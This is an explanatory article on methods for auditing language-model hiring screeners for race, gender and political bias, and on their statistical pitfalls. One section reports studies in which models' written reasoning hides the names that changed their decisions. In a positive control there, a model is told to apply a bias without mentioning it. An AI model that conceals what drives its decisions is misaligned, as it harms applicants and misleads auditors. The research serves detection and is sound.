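Rawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, select candidates for an information technology (IT) job from summaries of their resumes. The candidates included IT workers, accountants, chefs, lawyers, teachers, salespeople, and aviation and construction workers. After the model made its selections, the researchers added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the text that RoT analyzed.

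Words about occupations dominated the scores. Words associated with IT generally counted toward acceptance, and those associated with other professions, such as teaching or finance, counted against it. A sensible screener would produce this pattern, so RoT passed a basic check.

For race, gender and politics, the researchers report only their conclusion, without the three scores, a margin of error or the number of resumes. Their colored examples omit these attributes as relatively unimportant. Their code is public, so others could rerun the analysis to get the missing figures.

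They also don't report how well RoT's equation predicted the decisions on resumes. In a similar experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted photographs of cats and dogs, and RoT's equation predicted 97.6% of its answers on images not used in training. Without a similar figure for the resumes, a score near zero for gender could mean either that gender didn't matter or that the equation predicted the decisions poorly.

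The text version of RoT may also be insensitive to added labels. It scores every token with the same list of numbers, a, so the scores of "Republican" and "Democratic" can differ only because the two words have different embeddings. Any change to a that separates them also changes the scores of other words. RoT's version for tables gives each feature its own function. Using that version for the three attributes, and the shared list only for the words of the resume, would make a small effect easier to detect.

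### Race and gender were in the text

GPT-4.1-nano did receive information about race and gender. One published summary describes an IT worker named Ebony Robinson and refers to her as "she", and another describes a biology teacher named Matthew Walsh. These first names and surnames all appear in the lists that Veldanda and colleagues used to signal race and gender. The model could have responded directly to the names and pronouns, as in an ordinary name-swapping audit.

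The names also make the scores for the added labels harder to interpret, because RoT can divide one effect among several words. Suppose a name like Ebony Robinson lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 0.3. RoT might assign −0.1 to "Ebony", −0.1 to "Robinson" and −0.1 to the label for race. An auditor who looked only at the label would find a third of the effect. The auditor could recover all of it by adding the three scores or by leaving the names out of the text that RoT analyzes.

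### Most political statements probably disappeared

Neither of the two published summaries mentions a political party. In the 2023 study, the models usually left out the sentence about party volunteering when they summarized a resume. GPT-3.5 kept it in 2% to 13% of summaries, Bard in 20% to 36% and Claude in 18% to 38%, depending on the job and the type of name. Rawal and colleagues don't report how many of their summaries kept it.

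If few summaries mentioned the party, even a strong preference would produce only a small overall gap. Suppose 5% of the summaries mentioned it, and the model accepted Democrats 30 percentage points more often in those cases. The overall gap would be 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 percentage points.

The test could not have found political bias in the summaries without the statement. The researchers varied only the political label on each resume, so the label had no connection with the applicant's work or interests. A model that wasn't given the label could accept Democrats and Republicans at different rates only by chance.

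Among real applicants, party may be related to occupation, hometown or volunteer work, and a model could respond to any of these. Auditing an attribute missing from the resume is most useful for finding such indirect effects. This experiment could not find them because the researchers assigned the applicants' politics.

### Sorting occupations is an easy task

Ebony Robinson's summary is about 150 words long, most of them about servers, networks and two decades of IT work. Her degree is in exercise and sports sciences, but a screener looking for IT workers would still have little reason to reject her, or to accept the biology teacher. In cases this clear, a model could prefer one group and still give the same answer under any name.

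An employer who advertises an IT job usually chooses among many applicants with IT experience. The experiment didn't test that choice. A fairer test would use only IT workers, with enough borderline cases that a small preference could change some decisions.

### Which 2023 result the experiment matches

Rawal and colleagues say their findings match those of the earlier study, and they cite its workshop version, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models*. According to that version's abstract, the models were robust across race and gender but differed on political affiliation. The match is therefore straightforward for race and gender but only partial for politics.

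With full resumes, GPT-3.5's acceptance rates for Democrats and Republicans differed by 11 percentage points for teaching jobs and 21 for construction jobs, both statistically significant. The 6-point difference for IT jobs was not significant. The newer experiment tested only IT jobs and used summaries. The 2023 study had also found no significant political gap in its three main models when it used summaries. The newer result agrees with that finding and is not evidence against the political gaps on full resumes.

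### A real gap can look negligible

An auditor can misread even a correct score by comparing it with the wrong thing. RoT's scores for yes/no decisions are in log-odds, or ln[p / (1 − p)] for a probability p.

Suppose a screener accepts 92% of men and 90% of equally qualified women. The log-odds are 2.44 for men and 2.20 for women, a difference of about 0.25. Now suppose that adding the word "network" to a resume raises the chance of acceptance from 20% to 90%. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 2.20, a difference of about 3.6.

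| Comparison | Acceptance rates | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 90% and 92% | 0.25 |
| Without and with "network" | 20% and 90% | 3.6 |

The word "network" has almost 15 times the effect of gender. If software colored the text by importance, "network" would be bright green and gender would have almost no color. But a 2-point gap is about as large as GPT-3.5's race gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, and as the gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large US employers.

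The same score has a larger effect on borderline applicants. Adding 0.25 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of acceptance to 56%. An auditor should therefore convert a score into acceptance rates for the applicants being screened before deciding whether it is negligible.

The 2023 study had 1,336 versions of its resumes before adding any sentences, half with men's names and half with women's. If a screener accepted about 90% of a sample that size, the 95% margin of error for the difference in log-odds between the two groups would be roughly ±0.38. A measured difference of 0.25 would therefore not be statistically significant, and a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with acceptance rates of 90% for one group and almost 93% for the other.

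### Gender can predict decisions it did not cause

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 200 people apply for an IT job:

| Background | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| IT | 80 | 20 |
| Teaching | 25 | 75 |

The screener reads only skills. It accepts everyone with an IT background, rejects all the teachers and would make the same decisions if everyone's gender were different. It still accepts 76% of the men (80 of 105) and 21% of the women (20 of 95), so someone who knew only an applicant's gender could guess the decision fairly well.

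RoT rewards this kind of guess because it hides random features during training. When it hides the applicant's background but leaves gender visible, the best available estimates are 76% for a man and 21% for a woman. If background and gender are the only two features, the score for "man" approaches ln(80/25) = +1.16 and the score for "woman" approaches ln(20/75) = −1.32. The difference of about 2.5 is ten times the difference in the previous example, even though only the screener in that example treated men and women differently.

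The scores are correct as predictions. Rawal and colleagues state that RoT makes no causal assumptions, so it would be a mistake to read a score as proof of discrimination. The problem is also smaller in long texts than in a table with a handful of columns, where it could be severe. A 150-word summary contains many words about the applicant's occupation, and RoT would seldom hide them all at once, so gender would add less information.

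In this pool, the auditor can solve the problem by comparing men and women with the same background. The screener accepts all the IT workers and none of the teachers, whatever their gender, so the gender gap is zero in each group. In a real pool, men and women may also differ in ways that the file doesn't record. Yu and colleagues used path analysis to try to separate such influences, but this method requires assumptions about what causes what.

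The difference in acceptance rates can still matter legally, because the impact ratio is 21/76, or 0.28, far below the four-fifths threshold. The auditor can calculate this ratio from the acceptance rates alone, without RoT. An employer could reply that the rejected women were mostly teachers without IT experience.

### Predictiveness can also hide discrimination

A screener can treat women worse without making gender a useful predictor. Suppose the women who apply for a job are better qualified on average than the men:

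| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 54 (90%) | 54 (67.5%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants accepted | 54% | 54% |

A qualified woman is much more likely to be rejected than a qualified man, with log-odds of rejection 1.47 higher. But women and men are accepted at equal rates overall, so gender alone does not predict acceptance.

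RoT has to use the same gender score whether or not it is given qualifications. If training hides each of the two features half the time, the fitted difference between men and women is about 0.4, less than a third of the difference among qualified applicants. An auditor who relied on that score would find some bias but badly underestimate it.

Rawal and colleagues present a related property as a strength. They altered a set of medical records so that age did not correlate with diabetes, then trained a model to predict diabetes from them. RoT gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. RoT's result is better for a researcher who wants to know what predicts diabetes. An employer's lawyer would want to know whether changing an applicant's gender changes the decision, and SHAP comes closer to showing that.

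### Models that conceal the attribute they use

RoT did much better than LIME and SHAP in tests on models designed to conceal discrimination. These models based their decisions on race or gender for real records and on decoy features for artificial ones. The researchers built one model to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP, and tested RoT on both. The table shows how often each method gave the top rank to the attribute the model actually used.

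| Data and hidden attribute | Decoys | LIME | RoT, same model | SHAP | RoT, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records, gender | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS criminal records, race | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS criminal records, race | 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 2 | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

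The older methods had only one partial success, SHAP's 35% in one test, where SHAP still ranked one of the two decoys first for 41% of the records.

RoT ranked a feature other than race first for about a tenth of the records in Communities and Crime. That data set contains many social and economic statistics closely related to race, so RoT may have attributed some of race's effect to them. The same could happen with proxies in resumes.

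Race or gender was an ordinary column in the model's input, so these tests don't show that RoT can trace an attribute the model was not given. Each model was also a simple rule that followed the sensitive attribute on every real record, a far stronger effect than any in the hiring audits. To find out how small a preference RoT can detect in resumes, researchers could instruct a language model to favor one group, starting with a slight preference, and run RoT on its decisions as they make the preference stronger or weaker.

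### What an auditor can do with only a file

RoT works without access to the screening system, which is its most practical advantage. Rawal and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act generally lets market regulators examine the data sets of a high-risk system, a category that includes hiring tools, but doesn't normally let them submit new inputs. An outside investigator may also have only records of past decisions. With only those records, an investigator can't use LIME or SHAP to explain the system itself, or run a name-swapping test.

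RoT could then help the investigator decide what to look at next. If political party had a large score even after accounting for the words on the resume, the investigator would have good reason to request direct access for testing. But such records describe real applicants, whose gender, race and politics may be related to their occupations and experience. RoT's scores are therefore hardest to interpret causally when the investigator has few alternatives.

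### When swapping names supports a causal conclusion

An auditor who can submit resumes can separate the effect of gender from that of occupation. In the earlier example of 200 applicants for the IT job, the auditor would submit every resume twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Men's names accepted | Women's names accepted | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 80 of 105 (76%) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 2.5 |
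| Every resume under both names | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 |

The screener hasn't changed, but gender no longer predicts its decisions because men's and women's names now appear on the same resumes. If a difference too large to be chance remained, the names would have caused it. The same reasoning applies if the auditor randomly assigns names to a large number of resumes, as An and colleagues did.

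This conclusion depends on keeping every version of each resume in the analysis. If the model refuses to assess more of the resumes with women's names, dropping the refusals can leave groups that differ in more than the names. The conclusion also covers only the signals that the auditor changed. A test that swaps names and pronouns measures their effect on this pool of resumes, but it does not show whether the model penalizes a resume for mentioning women's volleyball.

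Rawal and colleagues varied names and political orientation on otherwise identical resumes, which is the right kind of design. If each resume appeared equally often under each kind of name, the combined scores for names, pronouns and labels would support a causal conclusion about race and gender. They don't report whether the versions were balanced this way.

### Names can change the summary

Summaries add a complication because the model that writes them also sees the applicant's name. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested ten models on summarizing resumes and retrieving suitable ones for a job. It found meaningful differences in the summaries, but most of the bias in the combined system came from retrieval.

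*Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined how names affect the way summaries present candidates. When GPT-4o-mini scored full resumes, Black and Hispanic women had the highest average scores and White and Asian men the lowest. But none of the eight combinations of race and gender was significantly more likely than the others to get the highest or lowest score for how a summary framed the candidate. A name can therefore affect one person's result without consistently helping or harming a group. RoT's average score for race would not show this effect.

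Where to swap the name depends on what the auditor wants to test. Swapping it in the full resume and producing a new summary of each version tests the whole process, including the summary writer. Swapping it in a finished summary tests only the final decision. If the first test finds a gap and the second doesn't, the summaries are the likely source.

### The test that should accompany the scores

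Once every resume has a counterpart with a different name, the auditor can count the pairs in which only one version succeeded and apply McNemar's test. Unlike RoT, this test doesn't depend on how an equation divides an effect among a name, a pronoun and a label. The count also shows instability that an average gap can hide, as it did for GPT-oss-120b.

Pairing also reduces the number of resumes needed. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave split answers in 5.8% of pairs and had a race gap of 2.12 points. With about 1,000 such pairs, an audit would have an 80% chance of finding a significant gap, while one comparing two unrelated groups of applicants would need about 2,900 people in each group. The number of pairs needed varies by model, since the later models in the audit gave split answers in 2.3% to 15.2% of the 24,024 pairs.

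The auditor should also report a confidence interval for the gap. Gao and colleagues calculated theirs with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of job postings, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the gap from all the pairs from those postings. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Treating pairs from the same posting as independent could make the interval too narrow.

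The same procedure can estimate the margin of error that RoT's scores lack. The auditor would repeatedly draw resumes at random, keeping all versions of each one together, then refit RoT and record the score for gender. In tests by Rawal and colleagues, fitting RoT to tables of numbers took at most 2.2 seconds, so 200 repetitions would take about seven minutes. Text would take longer, but the auditor could calculate the embeddings once and reuse them.

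To test for political bias, the two versions of a resume should differ only in the party named. If the system summarizes resumes first, the auditor should count how many summaries still mention the party and report the gap separately for those that do. Otherwise, a finding of no bias could simply mean that the summaries left the party out.

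## Randomised profiles, written reasons and internal activations

A name-swapping test measures the effect of one detail. An employer may also want to know how much that detail matters compared with experience, skills or price. Researchers can find out by varying all of these independently and using a statistical model to separate their effects.

### Weighing many attributes at once

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used this approach at Malt, a European freelance marketplace that employs all five of them. They created 10,800 profiles of web developers and 16 project descriptions, which made 172,800 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Malt uses, gave each pair a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the client was to hire the freelancer. Each profile had the first name of a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. The researchers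 left out Arabic women's names because they are very rare among Malt's developers.

They then fitted a linear regression:

score = α + Σ β_k × (attribute k) + error

Here α is the expected score of a reference profile, a European man with a master's degree who matches the project in every respect. Each attribute equals 1 if a profile differs from the reference in that way and 0 if it doesn't, so β_k is the number of points that difference adds or subtracts.

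| Difference from the reference profile | Effect on score, points |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No completed projects or ratings on Malt | −1.2 |
| Unrelated technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

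A freelancer with too little experience and unrelated skills would therefore lose about 2.95 points. Adding the effects this way accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Gemini's written comments treated a low daily rate as a possible sign of inexperience, which may explain why it was penalised even though it would save the client money.

The average effect of a name was practically zero, but a name could still change how much other attributes matter. To check, the researchers added terms for each group:

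θ × (group) + Σ λ_k × (attribute k × group)

In these terms, θ is the score gap between the group and the reference group when the rest of the profile matches the project, and λ_k is the change in a particular penalty for members of the group. For Arabic men's names, θ was −0.026 and λ for too little experience was +0.071. Compared with a European man with the same profile, a man with an Arabic name therefore scored 0.026 points lower if he matched the project perfectly and 0.045 points higher if he had too little experience. Men with Arabic names lost an extra 0.068 points for having no history on the platform. Gemini penalised women less for lacking experience or charging too much, and more for charging too little.

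Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. This overstates their results. The differences were less than a tenth of a point and went in both directions, while scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Differences that small could decide between two nearly equal freelancers but would rarely matter otherwise.

The result for gender also depended on the occupation. About 90% of Malt's web developers have men's names. A second test used profiles of writers of search-optimized web content, who are mostly women. In that test, women's names significantly lowered scores and Arabic men's names slightly raised them. Names also had a larger effect when Gemini ranked three profiles, which fits the larger gaps in other forced-choice tests. However, the published ranking prompt is a copy of the scoring prompt, so it is unclear what the model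 was asked to do.

An auditor needs only permission to submit profiles to use this method. Varying the attributes randomly or in every combination supports a causal conclusion about each one, but only for the invented profiles. The auditor also has to consider what each attribute includes. In French, a job title can indicate gender, and the published example of a woman's profile uses the feminine form. The measured effect of a woman's name may therefore include the effect of the title.

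### Contrastive input decoding

A regression can only estimate the effects of attributes that the researchers thought to vary. A model's written explanations might suggest others, but they may be almost the same for two versions of a resume. *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to bring out small differences by generating text that is likely after one prompt and unlikely after another.

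Veldanda and colleagues describe each step as choosing the token whose probability differs most between the two prompts:

next token = the token with the largest value of p(token | prompt A) − p(token | prompt B)

Suppose prompt A contains a resume that mentions pregnancy, prompt B contains the same resume without it, and both end with "The resume is not suitable because". After prompt A, the next word is "the" with probability 0.40 and "she" with probability 0.10. After prompt B, the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.04. Ordinary decoding at temperature zero chooses "the" both times. Contrastive decoding chooses "she", because its probability differs by 0.06 between the prompts, while the probability of "the" differs by only 0.01. The software adds "she" to both prompts and repeats the process for the next word.

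Veldanda and colleagues used prompts of this kind with Alpaca, the small open model that had shown gaps for maternity leave, pregnancy and political party. Only some of its explanations cited these attributes. Some said the applicant was unsuitable because "She is pregnant", while others described a mention of maternity leave as a possible liability, or Republican Party membership as a possible conflict of interest for some employers.

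These sentences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompt told Alpaca that the resume was unsuitable, so it had to supply a reason even for applicants it would have accepted. The method also favours words that fit only one prompt, so even a harmless added statement might have appeared in the explanations. The gaps in Alpaca's decisions are the evidence that pregnancy and political party mattered, and the generated reasons suggest how the model might connect them with unsuitability.

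Contrastive decoding needs the probabilities of possible next tokens at every step. An auditor can get all of them from an open model, but usually not from a commercial one.

### Company details and the return of race and gender gaps

To test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate, researchers need decisions that a known attribute changed. Karvonen and Marks found many such decisions after making their prompts more realistic. They varied the names on 111 of the information technology resumes from Veldanda and colleagues' study. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, four open models had race gaps of about 2 points or less.

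The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap of Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. All these gaps favored Black candidates. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern and favored women, but they were generally smaller.

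The researchers deleted statements in Meta's text about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, but the gaps remained about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favor of Black candidates and women.

Stricter screening probably explains some of the increase. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the short prompt and 40% with the realistic one, which put more applicants near the cutoff. If its preference had stayed the same size in log-odds, a 2-point gap would have grown to about 4 points. The actual gap was 11 points, so the company details seem to have strengthened the preference as well.

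When the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the Meta test no longer showed a measurable race gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, asking for a short explanation raised the average gap between the best and worst groups from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 when the models gave scores. The gap narrowed for some of the 18 models and widened for others, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. Based on the two studies, employers have little reason to expect that asking for explanations will make decisions fairer.

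### Whether stated reasons mention what changed the decision

Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to look for references to race or gender in the models' reasoning in the settings with significant gaps, and found none. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 resumes, its decision changed when the name changed, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases.

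In one pair, Claude accepted a resume under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. In both responses, Claude praised the technical experience and noted that it came from military and government work. It concluded that Williams's skills were transferable, but treated the same background as a reason Baker might not be among the top candidates. Neither response alone would give a reader reason to suspect that the name mattered.

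Some of the 63 reversals may have been random, in which case there was no influence of race or gender to mention. But random reversals would go in both directions about equally often, so they can't explain a consistent gap of 10 points.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of check. A language model proposes attributes that might matter, and software creates versions of each resume with the attribute strengthened or removed. The researchers use McNemar's test to assess whether the attribute changes decisions. Another model then reads the reasons given for pairs of resumes that received different decisions. The researchers call the bias unverbalized if at most 30% of those reasons cite the attribute.

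They tested seven models on the resumes from Karvonen and Marks. Five had unverbalized gender gaps, all favoring women, and five had unverbalized race gaps, all favoring Black candidates. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was also 4 points higher for resumes that showed Spanish language ability, which the job description did not ask for. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language.

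The models differed in how often they mentioned race. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok sometimes treated diversity as an advantage and sometimes dismissed the applicant's background as irrelevant. The researchers counted both as citing the attribute. Because their method stops testing an attribute once a model cites it often enough in its written reasons, the results can't show whether Grok's more frequent mentions of race went with a smaller racial preference.

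As a positive control, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or penalize particular attributes without mentioning this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and identified the right direction each time. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly excluded all 40 cases. The model that checked the reasons agreed with human readers 84% of the time. In most disagreements, it counted a mention that people did not.

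An accurate-looking reason can also be part of the cause and still conceal where the bias began. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in Qwen3-8B, using eight prompts from Karvonen and Marks to which the model gave varying answers. For each resume and type of name, they generated 500 chains of reasoning. They then restarted the model from each sentence to see how often it ended with "yes", and calculated the effect of a group of similar sentences as

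effect = average of [p(yes) after the sentence − p(yes) before it]

Sentences that called a candidate overqualified, for example, strongly pushed the decision toward "no", and names changed how often the model wrote them. Suppose that calling a candidate overqualified lowers the chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and that the model writes this about 40% of White men and 30% of Black women with the same resume. This difference alone would lower White men's chance of an interview by 0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points relative to Black women's. In the experiment, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for about 77.5% of the names' effect on average.

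An auditor would therefore miss the bias by reading one explanation, but could find it by comparing hundreds of explanations for identical resumes. The experiment used one small model and resumes chosen because the model's answers varied, so the percentage may not apply to other models or resumes. In tests not specific to hiring, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their output.

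### Editing race and gender inside the model

If instructions fail to remove the bias and the written reasons omit race, another option is to change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces. A characteristic such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a particular combination of these numbers that tends to be higher for one group than for the other.

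Karvonen and Marks located these directions with invented decision scenarios from an earlier study, not with the resumes. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, then scaled the whole list to length 1 to get a direction, u. For every token, the edit replaces the activation v with

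v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, u = (0.6, 0.8), and the groups averaged 3 and 1 along u, so b = 2. The activation (1, 3) has a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 along u. This is 1 more than b, so the edit subtracts 1 × u and leaves (0.4, 2.2), which has a value of 2. The edit gives every applicant the same value along u and doesn't change anything at right angles to it. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer while the model read the prompt and answered.

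The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the resumes had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Before the edit, the models had favored the Black universities' alumni. Since the directions came from a separate set of texts, this is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race and not just to the universities' reputations.

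Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects by running MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and by comparing acceptance rates on the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
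| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit made Gemma-3 12B more lenient as well as less biased. Karvonen and Marks attribute the change in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. If the edit had only moved two equally large groups to a rate between their original ones, closing even a 12-point gap would have changed the overall rate by at most 6 points. The researchers did not test whether the edited models still chose the better candidates, and MMLU doesn't measure that.

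Like integrated gradients, this edit requires the model's weights, so only the developer of a closed commercial model could make it. Each attribute also needs its own direction, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. It did not test removing the effects of pregnancy, disability or politics.

### Internal differences without a hiring gap

A search found no test of the same edit on models released in 2026. The closest recent work is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026), which used the same 111 resumes with two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024. Fuentes and Mueller looked for a direction in the models' activations that represents expertise, rather than race or gender. To find it, they averaged the activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners.

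Adding or subtracting this direction changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 49.6% of applicants, compared with 74.6% when the direction was added and 24.8% when it was subtracted. Subtracting it in Llama-3-8B lowered the acceptance rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. In Llama, however, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction may not represent expertise in the same way in every model.

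The scores also differed by the race and gender the names suggested, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between these groups. Fuentes and Mueller argue that tests of decisions can therefore miss bias inside a model, and that this bias might appear under other conditions. Karvonen and Marks's results make that plausible, since company details produced gaps in models that had seemed nearly neutral.

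An internal difference between groups may be too small to affect any applicant. The researchers changed the activations enough to reverse a large share of decisions, but the shift caused by a name is much smaller and might not reverse any. They could test this by moving each applicant's score by only the average difference between groups and counting how many decisions change.

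## Real applicants, human reviewers and court cases

Most of the experiments so far used invented applicants or put invented names on real resumes. In actual hiring, applicants differ in qualifications, the model runs inside a vendor's software, and a recruiter can overrule the model's recommendation. Much of the evidence about actual hiring comes from companies that sell hiring software or from parties to lawsuits, and both have an interest in the result.

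### How many employers use language models

In June 2026 Reuters reported that, according to numerous surveys, more than 80% of US employers and virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI tools in hiring. The story, published in Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), does not name the surveys. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) gives a figure of 73% from a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells resume services. Half of the employers in that survey said their tools rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone looked at them, a range that includes tools that reject very few.

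Neither figure separates large language models from older software. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. Some of the screening products they describe use variants of BERT, which turns text into embeddings but does not write answers. Others use graph neural networks, which learn from links between items such as skills and jobs. An employer can therefore be among the 80% without sending a resume to a model such as GPT or Claude. Some companies do use such models. The freelance marketplace Malt, for example, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to the employees who audited it.

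### Eightfold's test on real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a product of the hiring software company Eightfold, using about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. All four authors work for Eightfold, and they advise employers against relying on competing products.

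Software first removed names, locations and contact details from the resumes. The language models, which had not been trained for the task, then rated each candidate's fit for the job. In the sample prompt, the researchers listed six criteria, asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the model to disregard protected attributes. Match Score is a different kind of system that Eightfold trained on past hiring data. None of the systems received candidates' self-reported race or gender, which the researchers used only to compare results.

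The researchers counted a candidate as successful if, for instance, the employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. To calculate impact ratios, they treated everyone who scored at or above a model's median as selected. The table gives the lowest ratio for any group.

| System | AUROC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
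|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
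| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Two entries, Match Score's combined ratio and Llama 4 Maverick's race ratio, follow the study's group-by-group figures, which differ slightly from its summary.

Only DeepSeek R1 among the language models met the four-fifths threshold for race, and none met it for race and gender combined. But the low ratios do not mainly reflect a gap between Black and White applicants. These are the selection rates behind three of the race ratios, for five of the seven groups:

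| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

Both language models selected Asian applicants most often, and the lowest ratio of selection rates was between Native American and Asian applicants. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick, well above the four-fifths threshold.

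The lowest of seven ratios is also sensitive to chance, especially if some groups are small. GPT-4o's race ratio has a margin of error of 0.07 either way, so its true value could be above 0.80. The model selected 64.4% of Native American women and 61.2% of Native American men, but only 59.3% of all Native American applicants. Those who reported their race but not their gender must therefore have had an even lower selection rate, which contributed to the headline figure.

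### Why the selection rates cannot establish bias

A difference in selection rates can arise because the screener rejects qualified people from one group more often or because a smaller share of that group's applicants are qualified, as the earlier pool of 40 applicants illustrated. Anzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people of different races and genders may apply for jobs that differ in industry, seniority and requirements, and that their study cannot account for this. They still attribute the language models' gaps to inherent bias, a conclusion their data do not support. The models did not see names, but they could have responded to other proxies or to real differences in experience.

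True-positive-rate gaps, which compare only the candidates the employers chose, would help. The study does not report them or how often the employers chose people from each group. Even if it did, the labels would still reflect any prejudice in the employers' decisions.

The labels also favor Match Score in the accuracy comparison. Eightfold trained it on hiring data, while the language models had only a prompt. If recruiters saw its scores when they made the decisions in the test data, the scores may also have influenced the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The comparison may still help an employer choose between Match Score and a language model not trained on hiring data, but it does not show how a language model would perform after similar training.

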